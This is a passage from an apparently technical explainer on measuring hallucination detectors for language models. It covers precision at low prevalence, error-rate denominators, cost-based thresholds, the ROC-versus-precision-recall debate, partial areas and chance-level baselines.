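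These tests are more useful for comparing models. On all three sets of prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If a detector's TPR and FPR stay the same, a drop like this makes its flags less likely to be right. If the prevalence in the invented example fell by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, precision would fall from 8.2% to 3.4%.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card comes closer to measuring ordinary use. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.6 Sol write new replies, and used a language model to judge them for several kinds of misaligned behaviour. It describes the rate of fabricated facts as "very low" and says the judge has lower precision for this category. The category is probably narrower than factual error, because the search was for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty or misreporting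 completed work.

Precision is likely to be low when hallucinations are this rare. Suppose 50 in 100,000 replies contain a fabricated fact, and a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of only 0.1%. It would correctly flag 45 replies and wrongly flag about 100, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

Some kinds of hallucination have become rare in normal use but remain common in difficult tests. One example is software packages that language models invent. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. An earlier study found invented packages in 5.2% to 21.7% of Python samples, depending on the model. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) tested six models on realistic programming tasks and found a rate near zero.

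They found this low rate only after accounting for packages whose name in the public registry differs from their name in code. A simple lookup treats some of these as invented, which can make hallucinations seem more common than they are. The models and tasks also differed from those in the earlier study, so the comparison doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

### Errors per claim, per answer and per unanswered question

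Two error rates from the same conversations can have different denominators. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives two rates for each of several models that are now old.

| Model | Incorrect claims, as a share of all claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
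| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 Thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If its errors were independent, a claim error rate of 4.5% would mean that about 29% of responses had at least one error. The chart shows 4.8%, partly because its second column counts only major errors and perhaps also because several errors often occur in the same response. A user can't convert one rate into the other from the number of claims alone.

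A later test had a much larger gap between the error rates per claim and per response. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. In the same test, GPT-5 Thinking had rates of 1.1% and 7.3%. Its rate per claim was about a quarter of that in the production chart, but its rate per response was higher.

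The correct prevalence is the one for the unit the detector scores, such as a claim or a whole response. If the hypothetical detector scored whole responses, a prevalence of 5.8% would give a precision of 35%. Using the claim rate of 0.8% by mistake would give an expected precision of only 7%.

When a model declines to answer some questions, its error rate also depends on whether errors are divided by all questions or only by those it answered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides responses to factual questions into correct answers, errors and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and o4-mini on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini's error rate is therefore about twice as high per answer as per question, while o4-mini's two rates are almost the same.

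AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, uses yet another denominator. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines 16. The same 24 errors then give three different rates:

- **Per question:** 24 / 100 = 24%
- **Per answer given:** 24 / 84 = 29%
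- **Per question not answered correctly:** 24 / 40 = 60%

A rate of 60% on AA-Omniscience therefore means that the model guessed 60% of the time when it didn't know the answer, not that 60% of its answers were wrong. For a detector that scores every answer, the relevant rate is the share of all answers that are wrong.

The word "hallucination" can also refer to something other than factual errors about the world. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The accompanying text suggests that this benchmark counts misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, so neither figure can serve as π for a detector of factual errors.

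None of these figures can replace a random sample of the outputs the detector will score. Prevalence can differ between subjects within one benchmark, so even a relevant benchmark's average may not apply to a particular use.

### Choosing a threshold by review capacity

If reviewers can read only a fixed number of outputs, the simplest choice is to send them that many of the highest-scoring ones. A team that receives 10,000 outputs a day and can read 500 would flag the top 5%. Of the two percentile rules, only the one based on all outputs keeps the number of flags at 500.

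The table shows what additional review capacity achieves with the invented detector at a prevalence of 1%.

| Outputs reviewed | Hallucinations found, of 100 | Found among the additional outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| 500 | 43 | 25 of 400 (6%) |
| 1,000 | 58 | 15 of 500 (3%) |

Increasing capacity from 500 to 1,000 outputs finds 15 more hallucinations, which is 3% of the extra outputs read. Precision across all 1,000 outputs is 5.8%, nearly twice the rate for the extra outputs alone. The 3% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to hire another reviewer.

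### Choosing a threshold by costs

If the number of reviews is flexible, the threshold can depend on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that a particular output is a hallucination. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost(false alarm), and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × cost(miss). Flagging is cheaper when:

p > cost(false alarm) / (cost(false alarm) + cost(miss))

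For example, if a false alarm costs $1 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $20, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. This assumes correct decisions cost nothing. If every review costs $1, including those that find a hallucination, a correct flag saves $19 instead of $20, and the limit becomes 1/20, or 5%.

To convert a score s into this probability, the user needs the two score distributions, g for good outputs and h for hallucinations:

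p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × h(s) / g(s)

For the invented detector, h(s)/g(s) equals exp(1.5s − 1.125). At a prevalence of 1%, p reaches 4.8% at a score of 1.82, so that score is the cheapest cut-off. The table compares it with the cut-offs from other rules. Costs are calculated from unrounded counts, then rounded to the nearest $10.

| Rule | Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
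| Flag nothing | none | 0 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Highest TPR − FPR (Youden's J) | 0.75 | 2,244 | 23 | $2,700 |
| 95th percentile of good outputs | 1.645 | 495 | 56 | $1,610 |
| Lowest cost | 1.82 | 343 | 62 | $1,590 |
| Highest F1 | 2.30 | 106 | 79 | $1,680 |

At these costs, the threshold that maximises Youden's J costs more than using no detector. It would be the right threshold at this prevalence if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. The 95th percentile costs only about 1% more than the best threshold, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough.

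The best cut-off also depends strongly on prevalence. At 10% prevalence, it falls to 0.22, and the detector flags 90% of hallucinations and 41% of good outputs. At 0.1%, it rises to 3.36, and in 10,000 outputs the detector flags about four good ones and usually none of the ten hallucinations. The total cost is then only about 1% lower than with no detector.

The same rule has a simple form on a ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. The average cost per output is:

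(1 − π) × FPR × cost(false alarm) + π × (1 − TPR) × cost(miss)

All points with the same cost lie on a straight line with this slope:

slope = (1 − π) / π × cost(false alarm) / cost(miss)

For a smooth curve that gets steadily flatter from left to right, like the invented detector's, the best cut-off is where the curve has this slope. In the example, the slope is 99 × 1/20, or 4.95, which the curve reaches only near its left edge, at an FPR of 3.5% and a TPR of 38%. When hallucinations are rare, the useful part of the curve is therefore usually close to the left edge, unless a miss is very harmful.

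The relative harm of misses and false alarms can also decide between two detectors. In Lin and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned detector found three more hallucinations than Claude Opus 4.7 but raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra hallucination. If its advantage in recall is real, it is the better choice only when a miss is more than 83 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### When the score is not a probability

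Hillah and colleagues argue that detectors should report calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags, so that each user can decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. With calibrated probabilities, about 30% of the outputs given a probability of 30% are hallucinations. Their system gave a probability of about 30% to two packages that existed but had suspicious features, such as recent registration and no named author. Reviewing a package at that probability is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Blocking a package automatically requires a higher probability, because wrongly blocking a legitimate package does more harm than an unnecessary review. Hillah and colleagues also intend these warnings to prompt a review, not a block.

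Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a detector was calibrated where 10% of outputs were hallucinations, and it reports a probability of 30%. If only 1% of outputs are hallucinations in use, and the score distributions for hallucinated and correct outputs are each unchanged, the odds are 11 times lower and the true probability is under 4%. A user who flags only outputs with a probability above 4.8% would therefore not flag this one.

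A user without calibrated probabilities can test a proposed threshold by checking outputs that score just above and just below it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, about 4.8% of these outputs should be hallucinations, or roughly 10 in 200. A much higher share means the threshold is too high, and a much lower share means it is too low. The precision of all flagged outputs would be misleading here, because at the best threshold for the invented detector it is 9.9%, about twice the share of hallucinations among outputs at the threshold.

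With 200 outputs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so this check can't reliably distinguish 4.8% from the 3.7% found at the detector's 95th percentile cut-off. This matters little because the two cut-offs differ in cost by only about 1%.

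## In what sense can a ROC curve mislead when hallucinations are rare?

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the true and false positive rates at every threshold, but not the precision. Researchers have disagreed since 2006 about whether this makes the curve misleading when one class is rare, though both sides accept the same arithmetic.

### Drawing the curve from a ranked list

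Suppose a detector scores nine outputs, of which four are hallucinations (H) and five are good (G). From the highest score to the lowest, they are H, G, H, H, G, G, H, G, G. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops, each hallucination it passes moves the curve up by 1/4, and each good output moves it right by 1/5.

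| Outputs flagged | Last one flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | G | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | H | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 4 | H | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | G | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | G | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 7 | H | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 8 | G | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 9 | G | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The area under the curve consists of five strips, one for each good output. Each strip is 0.2 wide and as tall as the TPR at that point, so the AUROC is 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1), or 0.75.

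Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a hallucination with a good output. The four hallucinations outscore five, four, four and two good outputs, which makes 15 correct pairs out of 20. The AUROC is therefore a probability:

AUROC = P(hallucination scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

When a hallucination and a good output have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The diagonal leaves half of the pair's rectangle under the curve, so a tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair.

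### Why the class ratio does not change it

If we replace each good output in the list with ten that have the same score, the list has four hallucinations and 50 good outputs. Each good output now moves the curve right by 1/50 instead of 1/5, but there are ten times as many, so the curve passes through the same corners. The detector ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But at the threshold that flagged three hallucinations and one good output, the detector now flags three hallucinations and ten good outputs, so precision falls from 75% to 23%.

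In practice, additional good outputs have new scores instead of copied ones. The measured curve then varies a little from sample to sample, but it stays the same on average if the new outputs come from the same score distribution. For the invented detector, the difference between a hallucination's score and a good output's score has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

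AUROC = Φ(1.5 / √2) = 0.856

The prevalence doesn't appear in this formula, so the AUROC is 0.856 whether 50%, 10% or 0.1% of outputs are hallucinations.

### The case against ROC curves

The usual alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of performance when the classes are very unequal, because a large increase in false positives raises the FPR only slightly if negatives are numerous. They compared two algorithms on cancer data with few positives. The ROC curves looked similar and close to ideal, while the precision-recall curves showed plenty of room for improvement and a clear advantage for one algorithm.

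Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the fullest case for this view in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They began with two sets of 20 items, which the table shows side by side.

| | Balanced set | Imbalanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives | 10 and 10 | 5 and 15 |
| True positives | 6 | 3 |
| False positives | 4 | 6 |
| TPR | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FPR | 0.4 | 0.4 |
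| Precision | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Both results fall at the same point on a ROC plot, although most flags are correct in the first set and wrong in the second.

Saito and Rehmsmeier then simulated detectors on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, 1,000 times each. At a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%, one detector found 500 positives in both cases. It raised 160 false alarms with the smaller set of negatives and 1,600 with the larger one, so its precision fell from about 76% to 24%. They argue that a reader would call this detector good in the first case and poor in the second, and that the ROC curve doesn't show the difference.

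In another of their comparisons, two simulated detectors both had an AUROC of 0.8, but one was much better at the top of the ranking. The score distributions imply that, at an FPR of 1%, the better detector catches 32% of positives and the other 4%. The difference does not depend on the class ratio. It is visible in the ROC curves, which cross at an FPR of about 28%, but not in the areas under them.

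Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. In one test, where 111 of 13,555 candidates (0.8%) were real, two programs ranked in opposite order by AUROC and by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but its AUPRC was 0.054, about half of MiRFinder's 0.106.

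### The reply

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) answered with simulations of their own in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They used datasets of 10,000 instances with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 or 1:99, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The best of their three main detectors has the same score distributions as the invented detector. For all three, the median AUROC stayed the same at every ratio, while the AUPRC changed drastically.

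They also marked one point on the ROC curve of another simulated detector. Precision at that point was 0.87 with a class ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 with 1:99. Both figures imply a TPR about 60 times the FPR, so the detector separates the classes equally well in both datasets. Richardson and colleagues conclude that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the class ratio can calculate precision from the curve's coordinates by Bayes' rule. They argue that a precision-recall curve describes a detector on one particular dataset, and that people wrongly think its lower values reveal poor performance that the ROC curve hides.

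They attribute some contrary results to how other researchers created the imbalance. In a test on real antibody data, randomly adding negatives left the AUROC unchanged, while adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised the AUROC and left the AUPRC unchanged. The nine-output list behaves the same way. Adding 45 very low-scoring good outputs raises its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.975, because 195 of 200 pairs are now correctly ranked. This changes both the class ratio and the score distribution of the good outputs, but only the change in distribution affects the AUROC.

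Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, agree that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They say that it is meant to measure how well a model separates the classes, not to account for the costs of errors. They also warn that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, however balanced the classes are.

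Richardson and colleagues are right that rarity does not inflate the AUROC, and Saito and Rehmsmeier's own simulations show it staying constant. But Saito and Rehmsmeier are also right that a reader can't see from a ROC plot how many flags will be wrong. Readers can calculate this only if they know the prevalence.

### How the two areas weigh mistakes

Even if ROC plots are easy to misread, it doesn't follow that the AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that general rule. Their first theorem writes the two areas in a similar form:

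AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

Each average is over the hallucinations, with the threshold t set to each one's score in turn. FPR(t) and q(t) are the FPR and the flag rate at that threshold. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the AUPRC formula differs only in dividing FPR(t) by q(t), which gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds. For the invented detector at 1% prevalence, q is 5.4% at a threshold of 1.645 and about 0.15% at 3.09, so the AUPRC gives the FPR at the higher threshold about 35 times as much weight.

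The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement, swapping a hallucination with a good output ranked immediately above it. Every such swap raises the AUROC by the same amount, but swaps nearer the top raise the AUPRC more. The nine-output list allows two such swaps. The table uses average precision, a common estimate of the AUPRC that averages the precision at each hallucination.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
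|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After swapping outputs 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After swapping outputs 6 and 7 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Neither theorem depends on positives being rare. McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between the AUROC and the AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend the AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, or when misses are very harmful, because the user will then set a low threshold. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses and the user acts only on the highest scores. A team that can review only a few outputs is closer to the AUPRC case, whether hallucinations are rare or common.

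Their third theorem identifies a risk in choosing models by AUPRC when the data contain two groups. If positives become extremely rare in one group, and the model's scores for that group are calibrated probabilities, the single swap that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two members of the other group. For a hallucination detector, the groups might be two subjects, one of which produces many more errors. Developers who select detectors by AUPRC could improve detection in the error-prone subject while neglecting the other.

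In simulations, McDermott and colleagues gave one group a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking of the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both. The groups had 100 or 200 members, so the 1% group contained only one or two positives. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the gap in prevalence widened. The theorem is sound, but there is limited evidence that the effect is large in practice.

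McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim for the AUPRC. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, whose remark was about the curves, which show every threshold, not the areas under them.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

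The older advice is still common. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, says the AUROC can be "misleadingly high" at low prevalence because there are so many true negatives. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive for much the same reason.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, confirm that the AUROC doesn't change with the class ratio, but note that it doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors. They regard both the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve as useful if readers take the share of anomalies into account. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, reports both the AUROC and average precision, but selects models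 by average precision because a screening tool uses the top of the ranking. It adds that low prevalence does not cap average precision, since a perfect ranking scores 1 at any prevalence.

Studies of hallucination detection have used the same property to justify opposite choices. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), which compares detectors across languages, uses the AUROC because it is robust to class imbalance. This suits the comparison because models make more errors in some languages than others, and a measure that depended on prevalence would mix those differences with differences in detector performance.

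*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the AUROC and the AUPRC but calls the AUPRC more informative because few tokens in a response are hallucinated. It calculates both on incorrect responses only, so its AUPRC measures how well the detector locates errors in responses already known to be wrong. A detector in use would also score the tokens of correct responses. Hallucinated tokens would then be rarer, and precision at the same TPR and FPR would be lower, so the reported AUPRC would overstate it.

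### When the choice of curve matters

Many comparisons between detectors give the same result with ROC curves as with precision-recall curves. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's ROC curve is at or above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. At the same recall, both detectors find the same number of hallucinations, so the one with fewer false positives has a lower FPR and higher precision. This holds at every prevalence. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), on forecasts of yes-or-no events, calls such dominance the only objective way to rank ROC curves.

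The two areas can disagree only when the curves cross, as RNAmicro's and MiRFinder's must have done. Davis and Goadrich constructed an extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Detector I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Detector II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Detector I ranks over half of the positives very highly but the rest poorly. Detector II's areas match those of a ranking that mixes all 20 positives evenly with the 500 highest-scoring negatives. A reviewer with time for 20 items would find about ten positives with detector I and probably one or none with detector II. If the reviewer could check 520 items, detector II would be better because it would find all 20 positives.

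### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Comparing the invented detector with a second one shows the problem at a prevalence of 1%. Scores for good outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under both detectors. Scores for hallucinations have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 under the first detector, and a mean of 3.35 and a standard deviation of 3 under the second. The second detector's AUROC is Φ(3.35 / √10), which is within 0.001 of the first detector's 0.856.

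| FPR | Good outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Hallucinations found by the first, of 100 | Found by the second | Precision of the first | Precision of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 53 | 36% | 84% |
| 1% | 99 | 20 | 63 | 17% | 39% |
| 10% | 990 | 59 | 75 | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| 28% | 2,798 | 82 | 82 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 93 | 87 | 1.9% | 1.7% |

At an FPR of 1%, the second detector finds three times as many hallucinations for the same number of false alarms. The first is better only at FPRs above 28%, where either detector flags thousands of good outputs to find fewer than 100 hallucinations.

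A reader of a ROC curve may wrongly assume that a small FPR means few false alarms. On a plot 10 cm wide, an FPR of 1% lies 1 mm from the left edge and looks negligible. Yet with 9,900 non-hallucinated outputs, it means 99 false alarms, about as many as there are hallucinations. A precision of at least 50% requires an FPR no higher than about π, the proportion of outputs that are hallucinations. Every threshold that achieves this precision therefore lies within that millimetre, and most of the plot shows thresholds that few users would choose.

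The other misreading is to treat the AUROC as a measure of performance at a useful threshold. It is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, so 90% of its weight falls on FPRs above 10%. The range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector can therefore improve greatly in that range with little effect on its AUROC, and a small loss elsewhere on the curve can cancel that effect.

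Under McDermott and colleagues' first formula, an AUROC of 0.856 means that, on average, about 1,430 of the 9,900 good outputs score higher than a hallucination. That average is the same for both detectors, but about 660 good outputs outscore the median hallucination under the first detector, compared with about four under the second. The second detector's average is no better because some of its hallucinations score extremely low, with 13% below the mean score of good outputs, compared with 7% for the first.

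The AUPRC does distinguish these detectors at 1% prevalence, with values of roughly 0.1 and 0.6. Several other remedies also focus on the useful part of the curve.

### Recall at a fixed low false positive rate

The most direct remedy is to report the TPR at one or more low FPRs, such as the 20% and 63% at an FPR of 1%. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) does this for detectors that judge whether source documents support an answer. Unlike unsupervised detectors, some of these were language models fine-tuned for the task. The paper tests each model with and without written reasoning before its verdict, and uses the probability the model gave to the verdict as the score.

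Chegini and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. With reasoning, its average accuracy was 83%, and at its default threshold it caught 82.9% of hallucinations with an FPR of 17.3%. When they tightened the threshold to an FPR of 1%, the model caught 35.4%. If these rates applied at a prevalence of 1%, precision would be about 5% at the default threshold and 26% at the stricter one.

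Accuracy was a poor guide to how many hallucinations a model caught at a low FPR. The same model was 84% accurate on the HaluEval question set and 86% accurate on the RAGTruth set, but at an FPR of 1% it caught 43.5% of hallucinations on HaluEval and only 6.9% on RAGTruth.

Reasoning also made some ROC curves cross. Lynx-8B, one of the fine-tuned hallucination detectors, had a higher AUROC with reasoning but caught more hallucinations without it at FPRs below 1%. Chegini and colleagues attribute such crossings to overconfidence. As a model writes out its reasoning, its probabilities move towards 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. Some good answers then score as high as the most obvious hallucinations, so a strict threshold can't exclude them without also missing many hallucinations.

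This tendency had exceptions. On questions about COVID-19, another model, QwQ-32B, caught 70.6% of hallucinations at an FPR of 1% with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging its scores from the two versions raised the detection rate to 79.2%. A user choosing between the versions would need to test both on the intended subject.

Detection at a low FPR also depends on the choice of score. In tests on unsafe text, the researchers also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These scores ranked examples similarly to the probability scores, but at an FPR of 1% they detected no unsafe text on several datasets. Ties are a likely cause, since a model may state only a few different numbers.

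A fixed FPR describes only one point on the curve, and the right point depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of error is. The threshold also depends on very few outputs. With 500 good outputs in the test set, the five highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for an FPR of 1%, so by the 1/√k rule the threshold's real FPR has a relative error of about 45%.

### Partial areas and stretched axes

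The partial AUROC covers a range of low FPRs instead of one point. For FPRs from 0% to 10%, the area is about 0.041 for the invented detector and 0.070 for the second one. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.1, gives their average TPRs over it, 41% and 70%. Richardson and colleagues use a rescaled version, the McClish correction, in which random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. If m is the highest FPR in the range, then:

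corrected area = ½ × [1 + (area − m²/2) / (m − m²/2)]

The two detectors score 0.69 and 0.84 on this scale. Like the full AUROC, the partial area doesn't change with prevalence when the score distributions stay the same. In Richardson and colleagues' antibody test, an advanced model and a simple one had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.87. Restricting the area to FPRs up to 10% widened the gap from 0.02 to 0.07.

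Choosing m is difficult. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) recommends partial areas but warns that an FPR of 10% may already be too high in practice. Richardson and colleagues suggest using the area up to 10% for a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. But choosing 100 of 100,000 means an FPR of about 0.1% at most, so 99% of that range would require more tests than the researcher can run, and the area would again mostly reflect irrelevant thresholds.

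Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas altogether. Whether an FPR is tolerable depends on both the prevalence and the TPR, so a fixed FPR limit has no basis in the consequences of decisions. They also consider a partial area harder to interpret than the full AUROC. Their objection is weaker when review capacity determines the FPR range, but then the user could compare the detectors at that capacity.

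A logarithmic horizontal axis makes low FPRs easier to see without discarding the rest of the curve. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same width as the range from 10% to 100%. Chegini and colleagues use such an axis to show where the curves with and without reasoning cross. A logarithmic axis can't include zero, so it has to start at some small FPR. The smallest FPR above zero is 0.2% with 500 good outputs and 0.002% with 50,000. Richardson and colleagues point out that areas under the curve on such plots are therefore not comparable between datasets of different sizes. The enlarged left end of the curve also depends on the fewest outputs, so large differences there may be due to chance.

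Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a smoother alternative, the concentrated ROC plot, which replaces each FPR x with:

(1 − exp(−αx)) / (1 − exp(−α))

With α = 7, FPRs from 0% to 50% take up 97% of the axis. This version can include zero, but someone has to choose α, and different values can favour different detectors when curves cross. Neither axis shows precision, because the curves still don't depend on prevalence.

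### Precision-recall curves at the prevalence of use

A precision-recall curve shows precision directly, provided that it uses the right prevalence. If half of the test set is hallucinations, the curve shows the precision for a stream that is half hallucinations. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) makes this point about any test set whose class ratio results from sampling, and finds it surprising that people still recommend precision-recall curves for imbalanced problems. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* notes that the ranking of detectors by AUPRC can also change with the class ratio.

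*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to convert a precision-recall curve from one class ratio to another. Recall stays the same, and the odds that a flag is right change in proportion to the ratio of hallucinations to good outputs. On a balanced test set, the two detectors would have precisions of 95% and 98% at an FPR of 1%, which look almost equal but correspond to odds of about 20 to 1 and 63 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, dividing both odds by 99 gives the precisions of 17% and 39% in the earlier table.

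This calculation works only at individual points. Richardson and colleagues tried to correct the AUPRC itself by subtracting the prevalence, dividing by it, and rescaling the AUPRC, but none of these removed the effect of the class ratio. That effect depends on the shape of each detector's curve, so the user has to convert every point and then recalculate the area.

The converted curve is also only as accurate as the measured FPR. Suppose a balanced test set has 250 good outputs, and at some threshold the detector finds half the hallucinations with no false alarms. The calculated precision is then 100% at any prevalence. But zero false alarms in 250 outputs is also compatible with a true FPR as high as 1.2%, which would make precision about 30% at 1% prevalence. A small balanced benchmark therefore isn't enough to determine how precise a detector will be when hallucinations are rare.

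Any point on a straight line between two points on a ROC curve is achievable, because a user can choose at random between the two thresholds. But precision does not change linearly with recall, so joining points with straight lines on a precision-recall plot can greatly overstate performance. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only measured point has a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%. Joining it to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct value is 0.031. The risk is greatest for detectors that answer only yes or no, since they provide just one point between the ends.

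A user who knows how many false alarms are acceptable may not need the area under a curve. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) looks for the highest recall that keeps the share of flags that are wrong below a limit, instead of using the AUROC or the AUPRC. If at least half the flags must be right and 1% of outputs are hallucinations, the invented detector can find only about 2% of the hallucinations, while the second detector, which has the same AUROC, can find 61%.

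## What is the chance level, and how far can a useless detector stray from it?

The chance level of a measure is its average value for a detector whose scores carry no information about which outputs are hallucinations. On average, such a detector flags hallucinations and good outputs at the same rate, so its TPR and FPR both equal the flag rate q. The result of a single test can be very different from this average, especially when the test contains few hallucinations.

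### Chance values of the common measures

If scores carry no information, a hallucination is as likely to score above a good output as below it, so the AUROC is 0.5. Randomly flagged outputs contain the same share of hallucinations as the full set, so precision is π at every flag rate. The precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at height π, and the area under it is π. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives both areas in this way for a random medical test.

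F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of hallucinations. Under random flagging, a share πq of all outputs is correctly flagged, so F1 is 2πq/(π + q). The Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between flags and labels, is then 0. Accuracy is the share of outputs classified correctly, and the blind guess with the highest accuracy always picks the larger class.

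| Measure | Chance value | π = 1% | π = 50% | π = 76.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | π | 1% | 50% | 76.5% |
| Precision at any flag rate | π | 1% | 50% | 76.5% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| F1, flagging 5% at random | 2πq/(π + q) | 1.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| F1, flagging everything | 2π/(1 + π) | 2.0% | 67% | 87% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
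| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the constant guess | larger of π and 1 − π | 99% | 50% | 76.5% |

At a prevalence of 1% and a cut-off of 1.645, the invented detector has an accuracy of 94.5%, lower than the 99% it would get by never flagging anything. Its F1 is only 14%, but that is seven times the best F1 expected from guessing.

F1 has two rows because its chance value depends on how many outputs the random detector flags. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, propose using the flag rate that gives random flags the best expected score, which for F1 means flagging everything. In their example, 139 of 303 patients have heart disease, so the baseline is 0.629, and a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier both scored below it on the test patients. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no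 method that ignores its inputs has a better expected score than the Dutch Draw baseline, for any measure that does not depend on the order of the examples.

### Average precision in a small test

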